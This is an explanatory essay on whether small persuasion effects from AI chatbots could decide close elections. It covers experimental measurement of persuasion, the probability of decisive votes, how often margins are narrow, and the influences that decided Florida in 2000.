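# Can small persuasion effects from AI decide close outcomes?

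## The argument from narrow margins

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most research on it concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. In experiments, people who discuss politics with such a chatbot often move toward the side it argues for. The shifts are much smaller in ordinary use, and researchers disagree about whether they matter. One reason to think they might is that some elections are so close that a small change in votes could reverse the result.

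In an election with one million voters, Adams beats Baker by 502,000 votes to 498,000, a margin of 4,000. If a chatbot had persuaded some of Adams's voters to vote for Baker instead, each switch would have narrowed the margin by two, because Adams would have lost a vote and Baker would have gained one. The candidates would have tied after 2,000 switches, and Baker would have won with 2,001. The chatbot would then have changed about one vote in 500 and been decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it.

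### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument from narrow margins runs like this:

1. Conversations with AI move people's political views.
2. The movement reaches enough people outside experiments.
3. The movement becomes votes.
4. It points one way on balance.
5. Some outcomes have margins smaller than the result.

So AI persuasion can decide outcomes. Some people then draw a further conclusion:

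6. Researchers and governments should therefore judge the risk of AI persuasion by extreme cases and not by averages.

Steps 1 to 5 must all hold in the same contest. If chatbots persuade very well but only 1,500 of the million voters discuss the election with one, Adams wins even if all 1,500 switch to Baker. Adams also wins if 50,000 Adams supporters come away from a chatbot conversation thinking better of Baker but still vote as they had planned. If chatbots move 10,000 voters from Adams to Baker and 9,000 from Baker to Adams, they change 19,000 votes, but the net effect is a shift of 1,000 votes to Baker, and Adams still wins by 2,000.

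The conclusion is also modest, since a single case is enough to make it true that small persuasion effects from AI "can decide outcomes". The argument includes no estimate of how often this happens, which depends on how often a contest is close enough for a small effect to change the result while all the other steps hold.

Step 6 doesn't follow from steps 1 to 5. In the toy election, the chatbot changes one vote in 500, which is a tiny average effect, and only the narrow margin is rare. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 5 could just as well conclude that researchers should measure average effects and how often contests are close. Step 6 needs a separate reason to expect that AI sometimes has effects far above its average, on particular people or from particular systems.

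Several people have made all or part of the case for worry. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report mostly reassuring results from a field experiment, but add that effects as small as theirs "could matter in a close election". An article from Bocconi University makes a stronger claim: "A 5-point swing, applied across millions of voters, can decide elections." According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, a Cornell professor and co-author of two prominent studies of AI persuasion, wants campaign finance laws to require more openness about AI use. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organization Forethought, mainly fears future systems that persuade better than the best humans. That concern supports step 6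 much more than it supports the arithmetic of close elections.

The doubters mostly dispute step 2. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasiveness is the easy part and getting people's attention is the hard part. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, argue against a related worry, that AI will flood elections with misinformation, and also identify reach as the main bottleneck. Their longer paper, *Don’t Panic Yet*, argues that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, partly agrees with the doubters, questioning whether today's lab results carry over to the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterms and found none. Republicans did about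 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

That last piece of evidence counts against large effects, but it does little to weaken the argument from narrow margins, because nobody could detect a 0.2-point shift within a four-point polling error.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence for step 1 comes from randomized experiments. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 voters and toss a coin to decide whether each one talks with a chatbot that argues for Baker or with the same chatbot about gardening. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't. They may be younger, more interested in politics, or less sure whom to vote for. A coin toss spreads such people roughly evenly over the two groups, so a gap between the groups afterwards comes from the conversation or from luck.

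Suppose 46% of the first group and 43% of the second then say they will vote for Baker. The average effect of the conversation is 3 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. A rise of 3 *percent* from 43% would be only 1.3 percentage points. A real example comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which compared people whom an AI had urged to sign a petition with people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral. The signing rate was higher among those urged to sign, by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in another.

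An average effect doesn't show how many people moved in each direction. A three-point effect could mean that the conversation won Baker 30 people in every 1,000 and lost none, or that it won 80 and lost 50.

Outside the laboratory, many people never receive the message. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 voters to receive an invitation to talk with Baker's chatbot, and 600 accept. If the conversation moves those 600 by 5 points on average and the invitation does nothing to the other 400, the average effect of sending the invitations is 3 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. Dividing it by the share reached, 3 / 0.6, gives back the 5-point effect of the conversation itself. An election result depends on the 3-point effect, because the 400 who ignored the invitation also vote.

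Researchers measure attitudes on scales of different lengths, so comparing effects requires another unit, the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. If two people rate a policy at 40 out of 100 and two rate it at 60, the mean is 50, every rating is 10 points from it, and the standard deviation is 10. A conversation that raises each rating by 2 points then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the four ratings had started at 10, 10, 90 and 90, the standard deviation would be 40, and the same 2-point rise would be an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. An effect measured this way therefore depends on how divided people were to begin with, as well as on how far they moved.

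Chance could also explain the gap between 46% and 43%. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of 3 points or more would turn up nearly one time in five even if the conversation had no effect. Larger groups reduce this noise, but slowly. A plain comparison of two percentages would need around half a million people in each group to detect the 0.2-point shift that reverses the toy election, and the largest experiments on AI persuasion have had tens of thousands of participants in total. Since researchers are unlikely to observe such a small effect in these experiments, they can instead measure a larger effect per conversation and calculate what it would amount to across an electorate. That calculation is only as good as its assumptions about steps 2, 3 and 4.

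### A point on a scale is not a vote

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from step 3. Many studies measure how someone feels on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after, rather than whether they changed their vote. In the US part of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 0 stood for Kamala Harris and 100 for Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) specifies that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points "on a 100-point preference scale". 404 Media, covering the same research, describes the shifts in candidate preference in Canada and Poland as up to 10 "percentage points", which readers will naturally take to mean that one voter in ten changed sides.

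The same average change in attitudes can have very different effects on the vote. Suppose ten voters rate Baker from 0 to 100 and vote for Baker if their rating is above 50. A chatbot raises their average rating by 2 points. If all ten went from 20 to 22, Baker gains no votes. If one went from 40 to 60 and the other nine didn't change, Baker gains one vote, or 10 percentage points. If all ten went from 49 to 51, Baker gains ten votes, or 100 percentage points.

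How many votes a small shift in ratings changes depends on how many people start just short of the midpoint. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved up 2 points, about 2% would cross the midpoint, so one scale point would equal one percentage point of votes. The same would be true if ratings were probabilities, so that a person at 60 had a 60% chance of voting for Baker. But in a polarized electorate, where most ratings are near 0 or 100, a uniform shift moves far fewer people across the midpoint.

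One referee who reviewed Lin and colleagues' paper for *Nature* pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 is no tangible concession, and asked how many participants had crossed 50. Another suggested that some readers might doubt whether 2 or 3 points on such a scale have any real-world impact. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who signed their review, asked what a 50 means, since it could stand for equal support, equal dislike or no interest in either candidate. Simon compares a shift of 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and becoming lukewarm about beer, but still preferring white wine and ordering it.

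Treating a shift on an attitude scale as an equal shift in votes can also underestimate the effect. Velez and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's length. But when the researchers treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal, counting supporters as "yes" and everyone else as "no", the vote shifted by 21 percentage points.

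A conversation that changes attitudes more doesn't necessarily change behavior more. Hackenburg and colleagues tried many versions of their persuasive conversation and found no sign that the versions that changed attitudes most also got the most petition signatures. Voting also differs from signing a petition, because their participants could sign minutes after the conversation, whereas a voter may have weeks of news, ads and family arguments in between. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which found that AI beat the expert humans it was tested against, cautions that its persuasiveness may differ for higher-stakes outcomes such as the choice of a candidate. In the sentence from Bocconi University, "applied across millions of voters" assumes that AI would reach that many people, and if the 5 points are attitude points, "swing" assumes that they would convert into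 votes.

### Which effects are small

People on both sides describe the effects of AI persuasion as small, which is true of only some of them. The 21 points above, a huge effect by the standards of political persuasion, come from a conversation that researchers paid people to have with a chatbot that openly argued a case. Another group in the same experiment spent eight weeks using a chatbot that slipped in arguments about basic income only when they fit the conversation. The intention-to-treat effect for this group was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On the imaginary ballot, it was 1 percentage point.

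An estimate of reach has to count persuasive conversations, not users. For mass persuasion, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes, exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Multiplying the 21-point effect from the first situation by the audience from the second gives a shift of more than 10 points, enough to overturn most competitive elections. But most of those users are not having the kind of conversation that produced the 21-point effect.

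The 1-point estimate is a better guide to ordinary use, though a shaky one. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect on the ballot question. Still, 1 point of a million voters is 10,000 switched votes, and Baker needed 2,001. Even an effect this small would reverse the toy election if every voter used that chatbot as much as the paid participants did and if opinions of Adams and Baker were as easy to change as opinions of basic income.

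## What it takes for a small influence to change an outcome

### Before and after

Suppose the chatbot in the toy election switches 3,000 votes from Adams to Baker, so that Baker wins by 501,000 to 499,000. The chatbot was decisive, since Adams would have won without it if everything else had stayed the same. But none of its conversations was decisive by itself, because Baker would still have won with 2,999 switches.

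Several influences can be decisive in the same election. Suppose 1,500 of Baker's other votes came from people who would have voted for Adams if a newspaper hadn't endorsed Baker. Without the endorsement, Adams would have won by 500,500 to 499,500, even with the chatbot's influence. The chatbot and the newspaper would then each have decided the election. After a very close result, almost anything that moved a few thousand votes toward the winner can be said to have decided it.

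After an election, an influence either changed the outcome or didn't, but people may never know which, because the election can't be rerun. Before the vote, one can only estimate how much the influence changes each side's chance of winning. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a single voter's power in these terms, as the probability that a side wins if the voter supports it minus the probability that it wins if the voter supports the other side, with all other votes held constant. Holding the other votes constant ensures that the definition counts only the effect of the voter's own vote. A voter who switches sides may reasonably guess that similar people are switching too, but that voter's switch didn't cause theirs.

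The two views can lead to different conclusions. If a chatbot raises Baker's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, there is a 4% chance that it will decide the election and a 96% chance that it won't, even though it does the same thing in both cases.

### One vote among coin-flippers

The simplest influence to analyze is a single vote. If the number of other voters is even, one more vote decides the outcome only when the others split equally. In 1946 Lionel Penrose worked out how often that happens if each of them votes as though tossing a fair coin. Four other voters can vote in 16 equally likely ways, six of which are 2–2 ties, so the chance of a tie is 37.5%.

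With N other voters there are 2^N sequences. The number of tied ones is N! / ((N/2)!)², where N! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to N. So:

chance of a tie = N! / ( ((N/2)!)² × 2^N )

Nobody wants to calculate the factorial of a million, but Stirling's formula gives a very good approximation: N! ≈ √(2πN) × (N/e)^N, where e is about 2.718. Applying it to N/2 and squaring turns ((N/2)!)² into πN × (N/2e)^N. The large powers then cancel, which leaves √(2πN) / (πN), and this simplifies to:

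chance of a tie ≈ √(2/(πN))

For four voters, the approximation gives a 39.9% chance of a tie, close to the true 37.5%. For a million voters, it gives about 1 in 1,250. Because the chance falls with the square root of the number of voters, a tie is only 10 times less likely in an electorate 100 times larger.

This model would make single votes remarkably powerful, but it badly mispredicts how close elections are. With a million coin-flipping voters, as Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx point out, the margin has a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. A lead of at least 0.4 points, like Adams's narrow original lead, would occur in only about one in 16,000 elections. Penrose noticed the problem himself. According to *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016), he calculated that if voters were independent, the square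 of the winner's lead in votes, divided by the number of voters, should average 1. The average was much larger in 26 American presidential elections, and Penrose concluded that people were voting in blocs.

When each voter is modeled as a biased coin, a small change in the assumed bias can enormously change the estimated value of a vote. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined an election with 122,293,322 voters, the number in the 2004 presidential election, in which each had a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate. That candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, yet the expected value of one more vote for the candidate was 4.77 × 10^−2650 dollars. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, shows that if the 50.5% becomes exactly 50%, a difference no poll can detect, the same vote is worth more than a million dollars.

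If millions of voters decided independently, their individual variations would average out almost perfectly, and a candidate with 50.5% support would be almost certain to win. Real forecasts miss by more than independent voting would produce because voters follow the same news and live through the same recessions, so many of them shift together.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this explanation in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). If voters were independent, as the coin-flip model assumes, percentage margins should shrink with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of −0.5. If larger elections were no closer than smaller ones, the exponent would be 0. The best-fitting exponent for state results in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 was −0.16. When they removed the national swings from the data and randomly shuffled congressional districts among the states,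 which also removed the regional and state swings, the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts. They also found only a weak link between an election's size and its closeness in American state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections.

### One vote in a forecast

A better calculation starts with uncertainty about how popular the candidates are. I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer (1975) and Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild (1981) took this approach. Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, summarizes their result. In a large electorate, the chance of a tie is approximately the forecast's probability density at a vote share of one half, divided by the number of voters.

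chance of a tie ≈ (height of the forecast at 50%) / N

A forecast spreads probability over all the vote shares Baker might get, and an exact tie is one of them. With N voters, neighboring shares are 1/N apart, so doubling the electorate doubles the number of possible shares and roughly halves the probability of each. The chance of a tie therefore falls as 1/N, much faster than under the coin-flip model.

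Suppose a forecast for a million voters puts Baker at 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points of vote share. If the forecast follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), its height at 50% is 1 / (0.02 × √(2π)), or about 20. Dividing by the number of voters gives the chance of a tie, about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. The coin-flip model makes a tie 40 times as likely. If a coin toss settles ties, adding one vote for Baker raises Baker's chance of winning by half the chance of a tie, or 1 in 100,000. Switching one vote from Adams to Baker raises it by the full 1 in 50,000.

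Recounts and courts would settle a large election that came down to a few votes, but Gelman, Katz and Bafumi show that this hardly changes the chance that one extra vote affects who wins. Suppose Baker is sure to lose the legal fight when 500 votes behind and sure to win it when 500 ahead, with the odds improving gradually in between. One extra vote then raises Baker's chance of winning slightly at about a thousand different margins, instead of raising it a lot at one or two. As long as the forecast makes all those margins about equally likely, the small gains add up to the same total.

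American presidential elections add a second stage, because each state has a number of electoral votes and nearly all states give all of theirs to the state's winner. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, therefore multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied if its votes were necessary. Using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, they estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The average rose to 1 in 12 million when they assumed that the polls were underestimating John McCain and that the race was closer, as Borenstein (2008) reported for the Associated Press in *Odds are 1 in 60M one vote can decide election*.

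The averages hide enormous differences between states. A forecaster who uses the name pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016:

| State | Chance that one vote decides, 2008 | Chance that one vote decides, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 1 in 6.1 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Virginia | 1 in 7.9 million | 1 in 10 million |
| New Hampshire | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Colorado | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 1 million |
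| Nevada | 1 in 28.2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Alabama | 1 in 12.2 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Oklahoma | 1 in 20.5 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

In 2008, the chance that one vote would decide the presidential election was below 1 in 100 million in 34 states and 1 in 490 billion in the District of Columbia, according to a longer version of the Associated Press story. A large population doesn't make up for a state being one-sided. In pakremp's 2016 forecast, California had a 61% chance of being critical to the result, but a 1 in 4 billion chance of being tied if it was. New Hampshire had a 4% chance of being critical and a 1 in 40,000 chance of being tied if it was, so a vote there was several thousand times as likely to decide the election as a vote in California. A chatbot that changes a million votes in California and Alabama will therefore probably have less effect on who becomes president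 than one that changes a few thousand in New Hampshire.

### A bloc of votes

AI persuasion would move many votes at once, and the same reasoning extends to blocs. Baker wins if the final margin is above zero. If an influence adds one point to Baker's margin, Baker also wins every election that would otherwise have been a loss by less than a point. The gain in Baker's chance of winning is therefore the forecast probability of a loss by less than a point. For a small shift, this is the area of a narrow strip under the forecast curve, which is roughly its width times its height:

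change in win probability ≈ shift in margin × density at a tie

The density at a tie is the forecast probability per point of margin near an exact tie. For a normal curve with standard deviation σ, centered on a forecast margin of m points, it is (1 / (σ√(2π))) × e^(−m²/(2σ²)). In a toss-up (m = 0) with σ = 4 points, the density is 0.0997, so a one-point shift in the margin changes the probability of winning by about 10 percentage points.

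The second and third columns below use the exact areas under the curve, again with a standard deviation of 4 points:

| Baker's forecast margin | Chance of winning | Chance after a one-point shift | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| 4 points behind | 15.9% | 22.7% | 6.8 |
| 8 points behind | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| 12 points behind | 0.13% | 0.30% | 0.16 |

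The shortcut is less accurate where the curve is steep. For a candidate 8 points behind, it gives a gain of 1.35 points instead of the exact 1.7, because the forecast becomes denser across the strip. It works best for small shifts like the ones considered here.

It is easy to be off by a factor of two when using this rule, because a switched vote moves the margin by two votes, as in the toy election, while a vote from someone who would have stayed home moves it by one. Among a million voters, shifting the margin by one point takes 5,000 switched votes or about 10,000 added ones. If 1% of all voters switch from Adams to Baker, the margin moves by 2 points, and in a toss-up Baker's chance of winning rises by about 19 percentage points.

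The 2,001 switches that reversed the original toy result moved the margin by 0.4 points. In a toss-up with a forecast error of 4 points, they would have raised Baker's pre-election chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. Adding 2,001 new votes for Baker instead would have raised it by about 2. Both effects are much smaller than "changed the outcome" suggests, but neither is negligible.

The rule also explains why the coin-flip model gives such extreme answers. For a million voters, the model amounts to a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the probability density at a tie is very high if the race is exactly even. In Brennan's example, with 122 million voters, the standard deviation is about 0.009 points. A lead of 50.5% to 49.5% is then about 110 standard deviations from a tie, so the model gives a tie almost no probability.

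More realistic forecasts can also differ on long shots. Instead of a normal curve, pakremp used a t distribution, which gives large misses more probability. If both curves have a scale of 4 points, each point of margin in a toss-up adds about 10 percentage points of win probability under the normal curve and 9.4 under the t distribution. For a candidate 16 points behind, each point adds about 0.003 and 0.17 percentage points, a fifty-fold difference. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on estimates of what persuasion could do in a close race, but estimates for a lopsided race depend mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks a large miss is.

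The forecast also has to exclude the influence being measured. If a campaign's chatbot has already been in use for two months, the latest polls include some of its effect, and adding its full effect to those polls would count that part twice.

### Small chances and large stakes

A gain of 4 percentage points, or of 1 in 100,000, can still matter if enough depends on the result. Philosophers have mostly debated this for single votes. Barnett considers a voter who cares only about the public good, and multiplies the chance of casting a decisive vote, d, by the benefit to society of electing the better candidate, B. The voter should bear the cost of voting, c, if

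½ × B × d > c

The half is there because a tie would have gone to the better candidate half the time anyway. B is the average benefit per citizen, b, multiplied by the number of citizens, N. So if d is at least 1/N, N cancels out, and voting is worthwhile whenever b is more than twice c. Barnett notes that the US government collected about $10,000 per citizen each year. If one candidate would spend that money 5% more efficiently, the average benefit is $500 a year, so a vote is worth at least $250 to society for one year's benefit alone, far more than it costs most people to go to the polls.

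Barnett needs only two weak assumptions about the forecast to show that d is often at least 1/N. The first is that the favorite is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. The second is that, if the favorite fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that the gap is within ten points. The gap was that small in 11 of the 12 upsets he found in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning an election with a million voters, the favorite has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote, a range with about 50,000 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as any other result in that range, so its probability is at least 5% / 50,000, or one in a million.

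The philosopher Toby Ord independently found a similar argument in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, which assumes only that the forecast has a single peak. His minimum is twice the underdog's chance of winning divided by the number of voters, or 1 in 5 million for the same election. The actual chance can be much higher than either minimum. If the underdog had a 10% chance of winning, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 114,000 under a normal forecast of the margin with a standard deviation of 4 points.

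Barnett argues against ignoring chances this small, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If each of a nuclear reactor's many components had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, and the engineers ignored every risk of that size, there would soon be a catastrophe. The example fits mass persuasion better than voting, since a persuasive system takes many small chances at once.

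In *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), Brennan called the paper "great" and acknowledged that researchers now mostly use forecast-based estimates instead of the coin-flip model. But he and the philosopher Christopher Freiman still reject the paper's practical conclusion in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to help others that do the most good for a given amount of time or money.

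Freiman disputes that voting takes only an hour. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *How Is Voting Like the SAT*, he compares this to saying that a college entrance exam takes only a few hours, since both doing well on the exam and knowing which candidate is better take years of preparation. In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, he adds that most people would do more good by moving the time they spend on politics to private altruism. Another reply, *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), argues that many Americans live in states where an upset is much less likely than in Barnett's examples, and that even a tied state may not affect who becomes president.

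The point about safe states is correct, as the figures for Alabama and Oklahoma show, so Barnett's argument applies to fewer voters. Freiman's objections don't change the probability of being decisive. They show that a person with one vote may have better things to do, but not that the vote has no expected effect.

They are also much weaker when one actor can move thousands of votes, because the effort of working out which candidate to support is then spread over all those votes. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a critical post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, accepts something close to this. It says that a person who cares only about consequences "will almost never vote", but that someone with good reason to prefer one party and a lot of public influence is an exception and should try to persuade as many people as possible. Someone who controls a popular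 chatbot could have that much influence, whether or not they have good reason for their preference.

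## How often margins are narrow, and what has decided close elections

Step 5 of the argument is that some outcomes have margins smaller than the effect of AI persuasion. How much that matters depends on how common such outcomes are.

### Counting close elections

Most elections aren't close. In the US elections that Mulligan and Hunter (2003) studied in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, the median winner led by 22 percentage points in races for Congress and by 25 in races for state legislatures. One in 89,000 votes for Congress, and one in 15,000 for state legislatures, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt reported in *The New York Times* in 2005 that these votes came from one of more than 16,000 congressional elections, in Buffalo in 1910, and nine of about 40,000 state legislative elections.

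An influence that moves thousands of votes doesn't need a tie, so wider margins matter too. From 2000 to 2024, the 50 states and the District of Columbia held 357 separate contests for president:

| Winner's margin | Contests | Share of all 357 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points or less | 2 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 points or less | 12 | 3.4% |
| 1 point or less | 19 | 5.3% |

A push toward one party would have reversed only some of these, because that party had already won the others. Adding a point to the Republican margin everywhere would have reversed 11 of the 357 results, and a similar push for the Democrats would have reversed 8. House races are less competitive, with only about half a dozen of the 435 within a point in 2024.

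The presidency has been closer than these shares suggest. A one-point shift in the margin toward the Democrats in all seven elections would have made Al Gore president in 2000 and Hillary Clinton president in 2016. The same shift toward the Republicans would have turned Joe Biden's 2020 victory into an Electoral College tie, which the House of Representatives would have had to break. The other four elections were less close. Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, which settled the 2024 election, by 1.7 points, George W. Bush won Ohio, which settled the 2004 election, by 2.1, and Barack Obama won the deciding states in 2008 and 2012 by more than 5.

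The table below shows how many voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the closest results, with 2024 for comparison. The fourth column assumes that every switch happens in the states listed and that no state has more switches than it needs to flip. The last column assumes that the same share of voters switches in every state.

| Election | Winner's lead in the states that settled it | Lead in points | Switches, perfectly placed | Switches, spread evenly |
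|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Florida 537 | 0.009 | 269 | about 4,700 |
| 2016 | Michigan 10,704; Pennsylvania 44,292; Wisconsin 22,748 | 0.2; 0.7; 0.8 | 38,875 | about 520,000 |
| 2020 | Georgia 11,779; Arizona 10,457; Wisconsin 20,682 | 0.2; 0.3; 0.6 | 21,461 (for a tie in the Electoral College) | about 500,000 |
| 2024 | Wisconsin 29,397; Michigan 80,103; Pennsylvania 120,266 | 0.9; 1.4; 1.7 | 114,885 | about 1.3 million |

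People who say that a few tens of thousands of votes decided an election are using the fourth column. That number is right for a campaign that knows in advance which states will matter and can reach persuadable people there. The numbers in the last column are more than ten times as large, and they are a better guide for a chatbot that people use nationwide.

### Recounts and very small margins

Several races in the November 2026 midterm elections were very close. Democrat Jake Johnson beat Republican Brad Finstad in Minnesota's 1st District by 317 votes out of about 325,000, or 0.1 percentage points, according to Inquisitr's *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects* (2026). The state had certified a lead of 322 votes, according to CBS News's *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District*, so the hand recount changed the lead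 by five. In New Hampshire, four state House candidates won by one vote each, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). Districts there are small because the state has 400 representatives for about 1.4 million people.

A chatbot that moved 159 voters from Johnson to Finstad would have changed who represents southern Minnesota, but not which party controlled the House. The Democrats would still have had 259 seats, and 218 are enough for a majority. The House had been much closer two years earlier, when Republicans won 220 seats. Their combined lead in the three closest districts they won was about 7,300 votes, so fewer than 4,000 voters switching from Republicans to Democrats in those districts could have given the Democrats control.

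Recounts rarely change the winner. FairVote, a nonprofit that campaigns for electoral reform, found 36 statewide recounts among 6,929 statewide general elections from 2000 to 2023. Three changed the result, all in races where the margin in the first count was less than 0.06 percentage points. One of them was the Minnesota race that sent Al Franken to the US Senate in 2009 with a final lead of 312 votes. In *The Power of One Vote*, the Center for American Progress credits those votes with helping more than 40 million Americans get affordable health care, since the Democrats had no votes to spare when the Senate passed its health care law. According to the same report, 18 local elections in Ohio ended in ties in November 2021.

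Other countries have also had close national votes. In 2016 Colombians rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas by about 54,000 votes, or 0.4 points. Pedro Castillo won Peru's presidency in 2021 by about 44,000 votes, less than 0.3 points. In 2024 Moldovans voted by a margin of fewer than 11,000 votes, or 0.7 points, to put the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution. During the campaign, the government accused Russia of buying votes on a huge scale. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such results occur, but they show that narrow margins aren't confined to minor offices.

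Step 5 will therefore usually fail for a small effect in a randomly chosen election, but it holds fairly often for American presidential elections, where the stakes are highest.

### Florida in 2000

The closest of these presidential elections is also the most studied. Florida certified 2,912,790 votes for George W. Bush and 2,912,253 for Al Gore. The 537-vote lead gave Bush the state's 25 electoral votes, which brought his total to 271 and won him the presidency.

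The butterfly ballot used in Palm Beach County was one of the things that helped Bush. It listed the presidential candidates on two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. Bush was first on the left, and the first hole was his. Gore was second on the left, but the second hole belonged to Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, who was first on the right. A Gore supporter who read only the left-hand page could easily punch the second hole and vote for Buchanan by mistake.

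Wand, Shotts and colleagues, in *The Butterfly Did It*, tested whether the butterfly ballot caused mistaken votes for Buchanan. Of the 3,053 US counties they examined, Palm Beach had the most abnormally high vote for him. To check whether he was just unusually popular there, they compared election-day voters, who used the butterfly layout, with absentee voters, who did not. Among those who chose the Democrat Bill Nelson for the US Senate, 0.17% of absentee voters and 1.02% of election-day voters voted for Buchanan. Applying the 0.85-point gap to Nelson's 269,835 election-day voters gives about 2,300 mistaken votes.

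The ballot layout is by far the best explanation for the difference in Buchanan's share. Absentee voters may differ from in-person voters, but his share did not differ significantly between the two groups in any other Florida county. Each mistake took one vote from Gore without giving one to Bush, and the mistakes totaled more than four times Bush's lead. Wand and colleagues conclude that Gore would have won with an ordinary ballot and everything else the same.

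Television may have moved more votes. Fox News, a conservative cable channel, started in October 1996, and by 2000 local cable companies had added it in about 20% of the towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, studied. They compared the change in the Republican vote from 1996 to 2000 in towns with and without the channel. Once they took account of demographics, the size of the cable system and the local area, the Republican share had risen by 0.4 to 0.7 points more where Fox News was available. The channel reached 32.8% of Florida's population, and the state cast 5,963,110 votes. Taking the middle of the range, 0.55 points:

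0.328 × 0.0055 × 5,963,110 ≈ 10,757 votes

That is 20 times Bush's lead, and since these are switched votes, they would have moved the lead by about 21,500.

This estimate is less certain than the one for the ballot. It assumes that the average effect across towns in 28 states applied in Florida. It also depends on the statistical adjustments, because the raw comparison showed towns with Fox News becoming slightly less Republican than the others. An earlier draft of the paper, which gave small towns the same weight as large ones and included towns with unreliable data, found no effect. The authors give good reasons for preferring the later analysis. Even the bottom of their more cautious confidence interval, 0.12 points, would mean about 2,300 switched votes in Florida.

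Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, received 97,488 votes in Florida in 2000. The political scientists Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis estimated from ballot records that about 60% of his voters would have preferred Gore to Bush. If all of Nader's voters had split that way between the two, Gore would have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush.

The standard for counting unclear marks could also have changed the winner in Florida in 2000. Reporters for the *Miami Herald* examined ballots on which machines had found no vote for president or more than one. Wand and colleagues recount that Gore would have won by 332 or 242 votes under two standards for judging unclear marks, and Bush by 407 or 152 under two others.

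| Influence | Estimated change in Bush's lead over Gore |
|---|---|
| Butterfly ballot | about 2,300 |
| Fox News | about 21,500 |
| Nader's candidacy | about 19,500 |
| Most Bush-friendly counting standard instead of the most Gore-friendly | 739 |

### When everything is decisive

If these estimates are right, each of the four was decisive, because Gore would have won without it. The largest was almost 30 times the size of the smallest, and two of them, the ballot design and the counting standard, did not involve persuasion. An influence only had to change the margin by more than 537 votes to decide Florida, so knowing that it was decisive tells us almost nothing about how large it was.

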